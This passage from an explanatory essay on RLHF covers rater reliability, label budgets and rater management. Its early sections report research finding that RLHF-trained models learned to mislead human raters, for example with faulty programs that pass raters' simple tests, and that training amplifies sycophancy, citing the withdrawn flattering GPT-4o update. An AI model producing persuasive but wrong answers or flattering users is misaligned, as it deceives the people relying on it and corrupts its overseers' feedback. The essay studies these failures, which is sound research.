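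They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage, and the students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task, without knowing which outputs came from before training and which from after.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved | Raters who got worse |
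|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first case, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time. If each rater had the same 41.5% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of fifty would be right only about 11% of the time.

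Most raters got worse, so dropping a few gullible ones wouldn't have solved the problem. The students weren't making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, while faulty programs from before training typically failed the first one.

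The programming results also allow a rough estimate of the error correlation. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth and 0.63 with one another. If the truth were the only thing their verdicts had in common, they would correlate with one another at only $0.49^2$, or 0.24. With the truth held fixed, the correlation is

$$\frac{0.63 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.51$$

By the $1/r$ rule, any number of such raters would count as about two independent ones. The estimate is crude because it treats yes-or-no verdicts as continuous ratings and comes from ten students. But simple tests are a plausible source of the extra agreement, because passing the two simplest tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, more strongly than correctness did.

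### How realistic was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up produced much of this result. The reward models for question answering were given the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward only what sounded right. The training code also cut the passages to under 500 tokens. A language model estimated that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question, so the model being trained could learn to be persuasive but not to be right.

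They repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the predicted reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the code had cut about 30% of the problem descriptions.

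Wen and colleagues reply, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they withheld the passage on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer. This is true of many rating jobs, but their paper presented the set-up as ordinary training practice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't change how often those outputs fooled the raters. It is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such outputs. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is therefore better evidence about raters who can't see the relevant facts than about RLHF in general.

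Later work also suggests this but doesn't settle the question. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common. It didn't measure how many people believed the answers.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

A bias that raters share can matter even when it is slight. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

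Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training enlarges such a lean. In the standard theory, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is now the answer's predicted reward and $\lambda$ is how strongly training pursues reward. In the simplest case, answers that agree with a user's false belief all earn $d$ more than answers that correct it. The odds of agreeing then change as follows:

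$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times e^{\lambda d}$$

Suppose raters pick the answer that agrees with a false belief 62% of the time, which corresponds to $d = 0.5$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. A model that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time before training will agree with them 41% of the time after training at $\lambda = 1$ and 76% at $\lambda = 4$. Hiring more raters from the same population would only make the estimate of the 62% rate more precise.

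In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This works when researchers already know about a bias and can detect it in an answer, but they can't learn from the raters' votes that the bias exists.

### Eleven raters for speed and four for height

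The raters in the cases so far were wrong about something, but Chhan and colleagues also tested a group whose members had different goals. They simulated fifteen raters comparing clips of a one-legged robot. Eleven preferred the clip with more forward speed, and four preferred the clip with higher jumps. They trained the robot on the average of the two rewards and saved it after 25,000 and 100,000 steps. They then recorded 100 runs from each saved version, drew 100 pairs for all fifteen raters to judge, and computed the spectral weights.

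At 25,000 steps, the weights separated the two groups, with the dividing line near zero. Runs that were good for speed tended to be slightly worse for height, so the groups often chose different clips. By 100,000 steps, the robot's best runs were both fast and high, so both groups chose them and the weights no longer separated the groups.

The raters agreed on late clips even though their goals hadn't changed, so anyone who tested them only on those clips would have wrongly concluded that they all wanted the same thing. The late agreement also depended on training with both rewards. An agent trained only on the majority's labels might never have learned to jump, and the four would then have kept disagreeing.

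The four would have received low reliability scores because such scores measure everyone against the majority's goal. Suppose the faster clip is also the higher one in 45% of pairs. A rater who judges height perfectly would then appear to be right 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A cut-off would remove this rater, and a negative weight would be worse because it would reverse the rater's votes.

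The four raters' answers contain evidence that they aren't guessing. Two careful judges of height agree on nearly all the pairs, while two people who guess agree on only about half. A single score per rater doesn't show this pattern, so a project team should check the full table of who agrees with whom before dropping anyone.

Chhan and colleagues also simulated 110 raters who wanted speed and 40 who wanted height. A standard clustering method found two groups in the early weights and one in the late weights. When the researchers combined the early votes within each group, the labels were wrong about 1% of the time for the height group, judged by its own goal, and never for the speed group. A single score would have marked down the 40 height raters, even though their combined labels were nearly perfect. Real groups may be harder to find, since people's goals overlap and few projects have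 every rater judge every pair.

### Majority taste and correct answers

Selecting raters for agreement can remove a minority's preferences from the data. With all fifteen raters and soft votes, a pair on which the groups disagree gets a label of 11/15, or 0.73. If a project first drops the four who agree least with the rest, the label becomes 1. The reward model then learns a much larger preference for speed, and its training data no longer record the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly criticise the common practice of training on majority labels and filtering out disputed items. A consistency filter can also favour one point of view, as in PluriHarms, where the more consistent raters were also stricter.

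Some questions have correct answers, such as whether a program passes its tests. A rater who gets such a question wrong has made an error rather than expressed a different taste. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that averaging ratings works when people understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them through the rating form. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions.

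The reply is right about such questions, but it gives less support than it seems to for using agreement to test raters. Reference items measure skill directly when the correct answer is easy to check, and agreement measures taste when no correct answer exists. Agreement is most useful when a correct answer exists but is hard to check, and raters have no common reason to get it wrong.

Many rating questions also combine a matter of fact, such as whether the robot fell over, with a matter of taste, such as whether extra speed is worth a greater risk of falling. A project that asks about the two separately can score its raters on the factual question and keep their differences on the question of taste.

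### Telling a mistake from a preference

Asking raters the same questions twice distinguishes those who are guessing from those who have a different goal. The rater who carefully judges height and the one who flips a coin look almost equally unreliable when compared with the majority. But if each sees the same twenty pairs again, the first will repeat nearly all of their choices and the coin-flipper will repeat about ten.

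A stable error also persists when a rater repeats the judgment. Someone who mistakenly believes that the robot hand is holding the ball will still believe it next week. Distinguishing this error from a preference requires giving the rater something new, such as a second camera angle, the full passage or more time.

| Reason for an unusual label | Same question again | Comparison with other dissenters | Missing facts supplied |
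|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or carelessness | Answer often changes | Little agreement | No steady change |
| Different goal | Answer stays the same | Agreement within the group | Answer stays the same |
| Misread scene or text | Answer stays the same | Agreement if others misread it too | Answer changes |

Raters can change their answers for reasons other than carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a person gave clearly different scores to the same chatbot exchange. They judged that in 25 cases the exchange, such as a routine greeting, gave no basis for a preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have weighed competing considerations differently each time. For example, one rater gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Only four cases looked like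 confusion about the task. The counts depend on the researchers' reading of each case, but they suggest that an unstable answer often comes from a weak preference or none at all, in which case it shouldn't count as a minority view.

Wu found that people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable evidence of what they meant. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, this page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps, and in some of the other cases they praised details found only in the rejected answer. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which made the swap harder to spot. Still, a sensible-sounding reason is weak evidence that a label reflects a settled preference.

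### Scoring raters within their own group

The standard reward model assumes that all raters share one hidden reward. Distributional preference learning instead predicts a range of possible rewards for each piece of behaviour, and a wide range is a sign that people may disagree about it. This has limited use for judging raters, because careless answers can also widen the range and, as Chhan and colleagues point out, existing methods of this kind don't use records of who gave which label.

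Group-specific rewards are more useful because they score each rater against people who want the same thing. A rater who wants height is compared with the height group's reward, so they score higher the more carefully they label. This requires enough labels from each person to place them in the right group.

Grouping raters can also make a shared error look like a preference. Raters who all think that rattling a locked door's handle is progress would form a consistent group, get their own reward model and score highly when their labels are checked against it. Before training a separate model for them, the project team should tell them that rattling the handle doesn't open the door and ask them to judge the clips again.

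## Choosing and managing raters in working training pipelines

OpenAI described how it found, taught, checked and paid raters in three projects between 2019 and 2022. In the first, it relied on hidden tests to remove poor raters while the model trained, and had trouble keeping label quality high. In the later projects, it put more effort into teaching raters and talking to them. These accounts are four to seven years old, so companies training models today may work differently.

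### Hidden tests during training

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on tasks that included continuing stories in a happy tone and summarising Reddit posts. Scale AI, a labelling company, supplied the raters, who chose the best of four outputs. Showing four outputs together saves money because the rater reads the source text only once. The researchers measured how often two people made the same choice.

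| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but the appendix gives those numbers for two raters, so one of the passages probably contains an error.

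If the appendix is right, the raters' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers'. If each question had one right answer and mistakes fell evenly on the other three options, the agreement figures would imply that researchers were right 77% of the time and raters 65%. A researcher and a rater would then agree on 53% of summaries, but they agreed on only 38%, about three standard errors less.

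The raters seem to have liked copied sentences. The trained model copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and raters can check for copying quickly, so the researchers suspect that some raters did little more than that.

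To find poor raters, Scale asked a few trusted people to label outputs from the untrained model, and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It mixed these items into everyone else's work and removed people who did badly on them. At first, raters could not tell the tests from ordinary work, but the tests became recognisable as the model trained and its new outputs stopped resembling the old ones.

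The reward model also used labels soon after they arrived, so it might already have learned from a poor rater's labels by the time Scale identified that person. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had ended. They decided that in future they would collect a batch of labels, fit the reward model, train the language model with the reward model frozen, and only then collect more labels.

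### Teaching raters between batches

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. New raters first did paid practice on a shared set of examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers preferred and why. The researchers kept raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough. To support these raters, the researchers answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call. Raters were paid by the hour, so they didn't earn more by rushing.

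Before reading the original post, raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed once they knew what the post said.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. In 2019, the raters had been far behind the researchers on this measure. It isn't clear which change helped, because the team had made several, including asking raters to choose between two options instead of four, using larger language models and hiring raters from more sources.

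Raters' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. Much of this spread came from the difficulty of the comparisons, since researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time. Agreement between researchers rose to about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons, but their answers were then no longer independent.

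Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing labels that raters had marked as low-confidence. These labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out raters with poorer agreement didn't help either. Both findings fit the earlier rule that an extra rater helps if their edge over chance is more than half the group's average. The whole group agreed with researchers about 73% of the time, so an extra rater would need to agree more than about 62% of the time, and even the weakest raters on the hardest comparisons reached 65%.

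They did filter the labels they used to choose between reward models. For each rater, they found the confidence level above which they expected 80% agreement with researchers, and tested the reward models only on labels above it. This makes a small test set less noisy but also easier, because people are more confident about clear cases.

### Screening for InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions. Some of the requests were sensitive, so applicants took a screening test. The researchers compared the applicants' judgements with their own on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers. They also scored the applicants' replies to delicate requests, and asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7, but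 used their own judgement to make the final choice.

The contractors OpenAI chose with a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. OpenAI hired a second group from the same companies without the test, to see whether the model also pleased people who hadn't trained it. This group agreed 77.3% of the time, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have raised agreement, though it might still have served its main purpose of finding people who notice harmful content.

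OpenAI also told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A rater who followed these instructions could prefer a helpful but risky answer in the first stage and reject it in the second. A consistency check across the two stages would count this as an error unless the project had recorded which instructions applied to each label.

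### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

Some projects learn from customers, whom they neither choose nor train. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to improve a system that translates eBay product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers had given 148,000 ratings of one to five stars to about 69,000 translated titles, without being told what the stars meant.

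Learning from these ratings changed the system's BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2. When the researchers shuffled the ratings randomly among the titles, the score was also 28.2. Training the system to imitate the five-star translations raised the score to about 34, but so did training it on a random selection of translations. The improvement came from seeing product titles, which were new to the system, rather than from the star ratings.

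The researchers also fitted a reward model to the star ratings. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with ratings it hadn't trained on. The same kind of network reached 0.88 when trained on automatic quality scores, so the ratings were the main problem. Training the translation system against the reward model's predictions raised the predicted reward without improving BLEU, because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults.

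Kreutzer and colleagues blame unreliable ratings, and their checks support this. Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05). But the experts barely agreed with one another, even with written instructions. Their kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.12. Many product titles are strings of keywords, which makes their translations hard to grade on a five-point scale.

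Shoppers may also have rated something other than the translation, such as the picture, the product or their experience of the sale. Removing careless shoppers wouldn't solve this, because a careful shopper who is disappointed with a product can give one star to a good translation of its title.

The company's search logs were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the system for using the shopper's own words. For example, a shopper who searches for *candado* (padlock) should see that word in the title instead of *cerradura* (lock). This reward raised a measure of how well titles matched searches from 46 to 68, while training on the same titles without it raised the measure to 63. BLEU was almost the same with or without the reward, so the clicks improved the system's use of shoppers' vocabulary more than its translations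 in general.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) advise against updating a public system directly from user feedback, since some of it may be hostile or misleading. They recommend storing the feedback and training on it later, so that developers can check it first.

### Spending a fixed sum on labels

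A project with a fixed budget can buy labels on more pairs, several labels per pair, or labels from better raters. Suppose the budget is $6,000. An ordinary rater charges $1 per label and is right 75% of the time, while an experienced rater charges $2 and is right 85% of the time. A rater's edge is the share of labels they get right minus the share they get wrong, which is 0.5 for the ordinary rater and 0.7 for the experienced one. On close pairs, a label's value relative to a perfect label is the square of the rater's edge, so their labels are worth 0.25 and 0.49 of a perfect label.

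The table compares four plans. In the middle columns, new pairs cost nothing to produce, which is nearly true for short texts from a language model. In the last two columns, each pair also costs $2 to produce, perhaps because a real robot has to perform the behaviour.

| Plan | Pairs, if free | Worth in perfect labels | Pairs, at $2 each | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary label per pair | 6,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
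| Three ordinary labels per pair, all used | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 900 |
| Three ordinary labels per pair, majority only | 2,000 | 1,125 | 1,200 | 675 |
| One experienced label per pair | 3,000 | 1,470 | 1,500 | 735 |

When pairs are free to produce, one ordinary label per pair is the best plan. With the same number of labels, collecting three per pair provides as much information in total but covers only a third as many of the situations the reward model has to learn about. A majority vote also discards the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 result. When pairs are expensive, three labels per pair become the best choice because they provide more information about each pair.

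The experienced raters are almost worth their price. In general, a project can afford to pay one rater the square of the ratio of their edges times what it pays another, which here is $(0.7/0.5)^2 = 1.96$ times as much. When each pair costs $2 to produce, experienced raters are a better buy than single labels from ordinary raters, because a poor label also wastes the cost of the pair.

When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three raters, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Agreement above chance, on the same scale as the edge, rose from 0.44 to 0.54. If the raters' mistakes were independent of the researchers', the combined label was as informative as $(0.54/0.44)^2$, or about 1.5, single labels, but it required three. This estimate supports the team's usual practice of collecting one label per comparison.

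They still sent 10–20% of each rater's questions to other raters as well. Without this overlap, they couldn't have compared raters or shown them where they disagreed with one another.

Testing raters also costs money. In the earlier example of fifty candidates, testing each person on 40 known items uses 2,000 labels. The fifteen raters selected average 73% accuracy, compared with 70% for all fifty. With a budget of 6,000 labels, the test leaves 4,000 for new pairs, worth about 850 perfect labels. Using all fifty people without a test gives the equivalent of 960. Testing gives the better result only when the budget exceeds roughly 8,000 labels, assuming that the fifteen can do all the work. Ziegler and colleagues similarly report that in a short training run, finding good raters can easily cost more than the labels the project uses. A project can spread this cost by keeping the same raters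 for several tasks.

Ranking several answers at once produces more comparisons each time a rater reads a request. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to each request, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are much less informative than the same number of separate judgements, because a rater who misunderstands the request may get many of them wrong together. When OpenAI shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. It did much better when all the pairs from one request stayed together in a single training step.

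AI graders are another option, and some of the public datasets described earlier already use them. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so buying more labels from one model removes only part of the error. A grader that is right 75% of the time and costs one cent per label is therefore a worse value than it appears. Human labels on a sample of the same items would show whether the grader's mistakes are biased in one direction.

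### Choosing the question and the rater

A project can also save money by asking only useful questions. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* has the agent look back over each episode and request feedback on the actions it is least sure about. It doesn't fit a reward model. It combines "right" and "wrong" labels with the agent's own experience to estimate the probability $p$ that an action is the best one available. With $N$ possible actions, it then computes

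$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/(N-1)}, \qquad H(p') = -p'\log_2 p' - (1-p')\log_2(1-p')$$

$H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first step adjusts for the number of actions, so that uncertainty is highest when an action is as likely to be best as one picked at random. With four actions, an action with $p = 0.25$ has an entropy of 1 and one with $p = 0.7$ has an entropy of 0.54, so the program would ask about the first action before the second.

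The researchers tested this with four simulated raters who were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. One task was to give insulin to virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. The table shows the share of time that a patient's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range during training.

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
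| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having feedback at all, and choosing which questions to ask added another 5 to 8 points. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the questions made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that an agent in such a game may be uncertain simply because several actions are equally good.

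This method may help less with human raters than it did with the simulated ones, because the simulated raters were equally accurate on every question. Human raters tend to be less accurate on close calls, which may be the questions the agent is unsure about. When two answers are equally likely, a rater who is right 80% of the time gives 0.28 bits of information per answer, and one who is right 65% of the time gives 0.07. If accuracy falls that far on the uncertain questions, each answer carries about three quarters less information.

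The method estimates each rater's reliability but doesn't choose who answers. Researchers call that further problem active teacher selection. For a two-way question, let $P$ be the current probability that $A$ is better, and $a$ the accuracy of a possible rater. The chance that the rater answers $A$ is $q = Pa + (1-P)(1-a)$, and the expected information from the answer is

$$H(q) - H(a)$$

Dividing this by the rater's price gives the information per dollar, and the project can pick the question and rater with the highest result.

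If each rater is equally accurate on every question, this calculation leads to much the same choice of rater each time, so a project could hire whoever offers the best value. Choosing a rater for each question helps more when raters have different strengths. Suppose an ordinary rater charges $1 and is right 80% of the time on most clips, but can only guess about clips of a locked door. A specialist charges $4 and is right 90% of the time on all clips. On an even question about an ordinary clip, the ordinary rater provides 0.28 bits per dollar and the specialist 0.13. On a door clip, the ordinary rater provides no information, so the specialist is worth the higher price.

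The project team has to estimate each rater's accuracy while collecting ratings, and a program that always picks the rater with the highest estimate will collect little data about the others. A newcomer who makes two early mistakes might never get another question. Sending every rater some questions from a shared pool, as Stiennon and colleagues did, prevents this.

### Keeping track of raters during a long project

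Raters' standards can change as they gain practice or as the outputs improve. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, and found that the scores drifted as raters adjusted to the changing model. Their paper gives no figures, but it is more direct evidence of drift than Ji and Chen's maps. They also point out that if many scores fall on a few values, such as 7 and 8, a rater can pass the checks with a strategy that takes little judgement. The team switched to comparisons partly because of these problems.

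To detect drift in raters' comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches choices between a human-written summary and one from the same early model. If raters had begun to prefer one kind more often, their standards would probably have changed, but the preference rate stayed about the same. The check can miss small changes. With 400 such choices per batch and a preference rate of 60%, a shift of less than 7 points between two batches could easily be due to chance. The check could also miss two raters who drift in opposite directions.

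The batch check doesn't measure fatigue, which can come and go within an afternoon. A project could measure fatigue by placing known or repeated items near the start and end of each session and comparing the results. None of the OpenAI projects reports such a test, so their results don't show how long a session should be.

Raters also leave, and their replacements may have different standards. If old and new raters have answered some of the same questions, researchers can compare their standards even after the old raters leave. This requires a record of who gave each label, which some public datasets, such as HelpSteer2, leave out. OpenAI describes keeping good raters and dismissing poor ones in its projects, but doesn't report how changes in the team affected the reward model.

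Test items go out of date as the agent improves. This happened in the 2019 project, where the tests were recognisable. The obvious remedy is to make new tests from the latest outputs, but these are harder to write. In the 2020 project, the most difficult comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained model, and the researchers themselves agreed on only about 65% of them. A few people could discuss each new test item until they settled on an answer, but nobody has shown that this makes the answers more accurate.

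Reliability weights are least accurate at the start, when each rater has answered few questions. Adding imaginary answers to each record, as described earlier, keeps a new rater's log-odds weight moderate. Collecting labels in batches also helps, because the project can estimate the weights from a whole batch before any of its labels affect the agent. The project can also remove a poor rater's old labels and refit the reward model from scratch, although an agent already trained on those labels may keep some of what it learned. The evidence for early weighting comes from simulations, and the evidence for batches comes mainly from the trouble Ziegler and colleagues had without them.

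Raters may also be the first to notice that training has gone wrong. During one of the 2019 runs, a coding mistake reversed the reward, so the model learned to write whatever raters liked least. The instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The researchers suggest letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the assembly line.
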